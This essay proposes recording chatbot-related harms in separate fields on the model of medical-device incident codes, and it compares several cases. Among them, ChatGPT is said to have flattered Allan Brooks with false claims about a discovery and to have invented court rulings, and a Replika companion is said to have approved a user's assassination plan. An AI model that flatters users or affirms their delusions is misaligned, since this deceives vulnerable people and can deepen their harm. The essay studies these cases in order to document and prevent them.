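| Device problem | What went wrong with the device? | False negative result |
| Component | Which part did it involve? | Computer software |
| Type of investigation | How did investigators look into it? | Review of the device's log, information from the hospital |
| Investigation findings | What did they find? | A problem with the AI's training or validation |
| Investigation conclusion | What was the root cause? | The AI's training or validation process |
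| Clinical signs | What symptoms or conditions resulted? | Pneumonia |
| Health impact | What were the consequences for the patient? | Delayed diagnosis and treatment, a worse existing condition, and others |

The code for the device problem describes only what people observed. A coder can enter "false negative result" on the first day, before anyone knows about the training data. If investigators later change their minds about the cause, they update the conclusion and leave the observation unchanged. Similarly, the 1994 report could have recorded a blocked tube at once and left open whether the cause was the tube's design, its instructions or how staff handled it.

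IMDRF also has codes for missing information. In another of its examples, air passes a sensor on a dialysis line without setting off the alarm, and the manufacturer never gets the machine or its logs back. The codes for this case include "Device Not Returned", "Cause Not Established" and "Insufficient Information" about the patient's health. These codes show that nobody knew the answer, whereas an empty field might only mean that someone forgot to fill it in.

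### Why engineers say "use error"

Device makers used to call a mistake with a device a "user error" and blame the user. Newman (2019), a usability engineer, explains that they now say "use error" because the design probably allowed the mistake. The FDA, quoted in Today's Medical Developments, defines a use error as something a user does or fails to do that the manufacturer didn't expect. The result must also surprise the user, must not come solely from a device failure, and must cause harm or be capable of causing it.

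FDA's *Human Factors* illustrates this with a nurse who misunderstands an infusion pump's default settings while changing the concentration of a drug, and the patient receives a threefold overdose. The pump worked and the nurse made a mistake, but changing the default settings might do more to prevent the next overdose than retraining her. FDA's *Infusion Pumps* links many of the reported problems with these pumps to deficiencies in design and engineering, which can contribute to what the page still calls "user error".

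Today's Medical Developments quotes the international usability standard, IEC 62366, as calling use errors "the direct result of poor user interface design". This is too strong as a general rule, because it moves the automatic blame from the user to the manufacturer. The FDA says only that poor design may be the cause, so investigators still have to find out whether it was.

"Use error" fits the lawyer who files an invented ruling because it looks exactly like a real one. It fits the frightened man less well, since he described a worry to a product built for conversation, got a reply, and made no identifiable mistake.

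A neutral term also doesn't stop a company from blaming the user. In an example from IMDRF's guide, a patient breaks a hip implant during intensive sport, and the conclusion is coded "Failure to Follow Instructions" because the instructions ruled out such sport. Manufacturers investigate these cases and choose the code themselves. If OpenAI coded the bromide poisoning or Adam Raine's death, it could point to its terms of use and reach the same conclusion. Separate fields would at least keep what ChatGPT wrote on record, so others could use it to dispute that conclusion.

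OpenAI's misuse defense in the Raine case resembles "abnormal use", a category in device regulation. Medtec China's *Why human factors terminology needs updating* explains that this covers intentional actions whose risk the manufacturer can't reasonably control. The FDA counts only intentional abuse, while the IEC standard is broader. A teenager who confides suicidal thoughts isn't abusing a chatbot. The risk was also at least partly within OpenAI's control, since its later models discouraged self-harm much more often in *DelusionEval*.

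### Four cases in separate fields

Ordinary chatbots aren't usually medical devices, so device regulators don't normally collect reports about them. The table below adapts IMDRF's fields to three real cases and the invented case of the frightened man. It leaves out the component field, which would add little, and includes a new field for the person's condition beforehand.

| Field | Bromide poisoning | Allan Brooks | Invented rulings (Mata v. Avianca) | The frightened man |
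|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the chatbot wrote | Insufficient information | False claims about his discovery, constant praise, hints of sentience | Court rulings that don't exist | True facts about cameras and phones, and support for his fear |
| Evidence available | Blood tests, the man's account, a later test of ChatGPT 3.5 | The full chat log | The lawyers' brief | The full exchange |
| Condition beforehand | No psychiatric history | No known history of mental illness | Not applicable | Weeks of bad sleep, and a belief that people were watching him |
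| Symptoms | Paranoia, hallucinations, very high blood bromide | Conviction of a great discovery, fear of surveillance, no reported diagnosis | None | A firmer belief, then no sleep |
| Consequences | An involuntary psychiatric hold and three weeks in hospital | Messages to security agencies, weeks of distress | A fine | He stops going to work |
| Conclusion about cause | Bromide, with ChatGPT's part unknown | False statements and sycophancy together | ChatGPT invented the rulings and the lawyers relied on them | Agreement probably contributed |

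A search for paranoid symptoms would now find the bromide poisoning, Brooks and the frightened man, while a search for false statements would find Brooks and the invented rulings. The AI Incident Database, which gives each incident a single domain label, instead groups the bromide poisoning with the invented rulings.

Three of IMDRF's rules would have to change for this to work with chatbots. Under one of them, coders are not supposed to record conditions that existed before the event. If a paraplegic patient falls because a wheelchair malfunctions, they code the fall and leave out the paraplegia. That makes sense for wheelchairs, but chatbots seemed to have amplified existing symptoms in 18 of Vanderbilt's 28 cases, and coders can't tell whether a chatbot amplified symptoms or catalyzed them without knowing the person's earlier condition. IMDRF does have a code for the worsening of an existing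 condition, which would suit many of these patients.

Coders also leave out any harm they can't confirm was related to the device. Almost nobody can confirm that a chatbot caused a delusion, so under this rule a database would contain very few delusions. It would be better to record the symptom and rate the strength of the evidence for a link in a separate field.

IMDRF also tells coders not to record a device's normal function as a problem. An alarm that correctly warns of a low battery isn't a malfunction, but a developer could argue that agreeing with users is normal for a chatbot too. In one of the teaching examples, a defibrillator works as intended, the patient dies, and the coder rules out a device problem and marks the death as unrelated. That is right for a defibrillator that correctly withheld a shock, but using the same codes for the frightened man would leave the event out of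 the record. The field should therefore describe what a chatbot wrote, whether or not anyone considers it a fault.

### What only the chat log can show

Adding fields can't make up for the missing chat log in the bromide case. If the man found the log, a coder could replace "insufficient information" with "recommended bromide as food" or "correct chemistry, no warning". The conclusion about ChatGPT's role would probably change too, but the fields about his illness could stay the same.

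Missing logs also make totals uncertain. Suppose a regulator receives 100 reports of reinforced delusions. In 40 of them the log contains false statements that supported the delusion, in 15 it contains none, and in 45 there is no log. The share of cases with such statements is between 40% and 85%. If coders had to choose one label for every report, they would be guessing in 45 cases, and the published figure would look much more certain than it was. Using only the 55 cases with logs gives 73%, but applying that figure to all 100 assumes that people who keep and share their logs had similar conversations to people who don't.

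Even a complete log leaves out most of a person's life. It might not show, for example, that Brooks's friends were enthusiastic about his theory, and it can't show whether someone would have become ill without the chatbot.

### Can a person and a chatbot share a delusion?

In *Hallucinating with AI*, Osler (2025), a philosopher at the University of Exeter, questions the division between the output and the person. Osler begins with distributed cognition, the theory that thinking can take place across a person and the things or people around them. A well-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps the address of a museum in a notebook. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that the notebook is part of Otto's memory because it does what memory does for other people. A long-married couple can also remember an event together. If both have the same false memory,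 talking about it can make them more confident than either would have been alone.

For Osler, the degree of this sharing depends on how easily the person can reach the other party, how much they trust it, and how closely it is adapted to them. A chatbot that someone consults every day and that remembers earlier conversations rates high on all three.

Osler describes two ways such a system can go wrong. In an updated version of the story, Otto asks a chatbot to remind him of his favourite places in New York, and the chatbot includes an invented "Yankee Museum for Contemporary Art". If it also shows him a generated picture of himself there, he may come to remember visiting. Osler's other example is Jaswant Singh Chail, the Windsor Castle intruder whom Torous cites. Chail told Sarai, his Replika chatbot companion, that he was an assassin, and Sarai replied that it was impressed.

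Sarai helped Chail store and develop his plan, much as a notebook might. Unlike Otto's notebook, it also approved of the plan, as a friend might. Osler suggests that this approval may have made the delusion feel like part of a shared reality, which might help explain why Chail acted on it when people with delusions often don't. Osler presents this as speculation, and one case can't test it.

The argument works well against using a single label. Calling Chail's case a model error would leave out the belief he brought to the conversation, and calling it psychosis would leave out Sarai. One could also argue that if the delusion belongs to the pair, the error belongs to neither side, so separate fields would divide things that never existed apart. Engineers would then correct the model's sentences and psychiatrists would treat patients, but nobody would address the interaction between model and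 user. Mehta and colleagues found mutual influence in chat logs, which gives this argument some support.

Osler doesn't go that far. Osler says that the AI introduced the error in Otto's case and that the user did in Chail's. This difference matters for prevention, since looking up the museum would protect Otto, while Chail needed a chatbot that didn't approve of his plan. A report can also record the parts of a joint process without treating them as independent. The nurse's overdose came from the default settings and her misunderstanding together, and a good report describes both.

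Osler's argument does support adding another field to record who introduced the belief and how it developed. ChatGPT introduced the invented rulings, while the frightened man brought his own fear. ChatGPT turned Brooks's loose idea about numbers into a named theory with supposed proofs. The man with bromide poisoning had already decided to give up chloride, but nobody knows whether he or ChatGPT first mentioned bromide.

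The field for false statements also needs an option for claims that nobody can check. Osler describes asking Claude how to retrieve a huge inheritance that her mother is hiding in a Swiss vault. Claude accepts the story and suggests talking to her mother, researching Swiss law and hiring a lawyer. The advice would be sensible if the vault existed, but Claude cannot check whether it does. Osler therefore doubts that fact-checking and less sycophancy will fully solve the problem.

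Osler's choice of words is less helpful than the argument. University of Exeter's *Generative AI does not just hallucinate at us* presents the research as a study of how people can "hallucinate with AI", but most of the examples are delusions. Osler acknowledges using "hallucination" loosely and accepts that readers can treat the paper as an argument about delusions alone. Reading it that way loses nothing important and avoids using one word for both an invented museum and a psychotic belief.

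### The reader and the wider effects

Another objection is that error categories leave out the reader. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) point out in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* that taxonomies of hallucination compare the output with a source or with the facts, so they classify only the text. A cautious error that a user notices gets the same label as a confident one that a user acts on. This criticism is correct, but it is a reason to add a field about the reader while keeping the one about the text.

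Their definitions make the same separation. Hallucination is a property of the output, while "perceived reliability" is the user's judgement of that output, which they measure with ten short questions. In a supervised trial, 193 people gave 386 ratings on a scale from −1 to 1. On average, they rated factual accuracy at 0.34, the ability to verify sources at 0.18 and the honesty of the presentation at 0.09. Nobody checked whether the answers were correct, so the ratings measure only people's opinions of the answers.

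For someone with a delusion, a high score could be a bad sign. Brooks would presumably have rated ChatGPT as very reliable in the week it told him he had cracked 1024-bit keys. The danger was that he trusted false output, and a record can show this only if it lists his trust and the falsehood separately.

In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) argue that evaluators can't judge harm from a model's capabilities alone and must also study how people interact with the model and how it affects society. Fields for the output and the person cover much of the model's capabilities and its interaction with people, but not its effects on society. For example, a file on one ruling that a model invented can't show whether courts are spending more time checking citations. IMDRF's 2020 document acknowledges a similar gap in its codes, which don't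 record whether a problem is confined to one case or affects many devices.

This shows that incident records aren't enough on their own, but it doesn't show that the fields should be merged. Weidinger and colleagues themselves listed misinformation separately from human-computer interaction harms in a 2022 taxonomy, which *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) summarises. That study also shows that researchers can use several fields for AI incidents, since it sorts 202 privacy and ethical incidents by type, cause, responsible entity, impact and who disclosed them. It found that developers and users report too little, which no coding scheme can fix.

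### What detailed coding costs

Detailed codes take a lot of upkeep. In 2020 IMDRF expected changes to be infrequent, because each one forces companies, hospitals and regulators to reprogram their systems. But the release notes from IMDRF (2026) list 40 new terms, 171 modified ones and four retired ones. IMDRF received 380 requests for changes and accepted 128. Chatbots change faster than medical devices such as hip implants, so codes for their behaviour would probably need revising even more often.

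Even experts find the codes hard to apply. In a teaching example about a powered wheelchair, IMDRF's guide puts a code for conclusions in the field for findings. In the dialysis example, the patient is anxious until a doctor's visit, but the guide codes the clinical signs only as "Insufficient Information". Omitting anxiety may not matter much for a dialysis machine, but similar omissions would be a serious problem in a database of psychological harm.

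More fields also give coders more chances to disagree. If two coders agree 90% of the time on each of six fields, and their disagreements are independent, they will produce identical records only 53% of the time ($0.9^6$). A single label with 90% agreement looks more reliable but contains much less information. Anyone counting cases by symptom needs agreement only on that field, so coders should publish their agreement for each field. They will probably agree less about causes than about harms, as Jiao and colleagues found for incidents involving children.

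Privacy is a harder problem for chatbots than for most devices. A pump's log records doses and alarms, while a chat log can contain a person's fears, romances and family quarrels. Removing the name may not be enough, because anyone who had read the news would recognise a Canadian recruiter who believed he had broken encryption. A small group of reviewers could read the logs with the users' consent and publish only totals, but someone in a psychotic episode may be unable to consent.

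These drawbacks are easiest to justify for deaths and hospital admissions. For less serious cases, four fields would preserve most of the benefit: what the chatbot wrote, what happened to the person, what evidence the coder saw, and how strongly that evidence links the two. Even four fields are probably more than necessary when, for example, a lawyer catches a ruling the chatbot invented before filing it.
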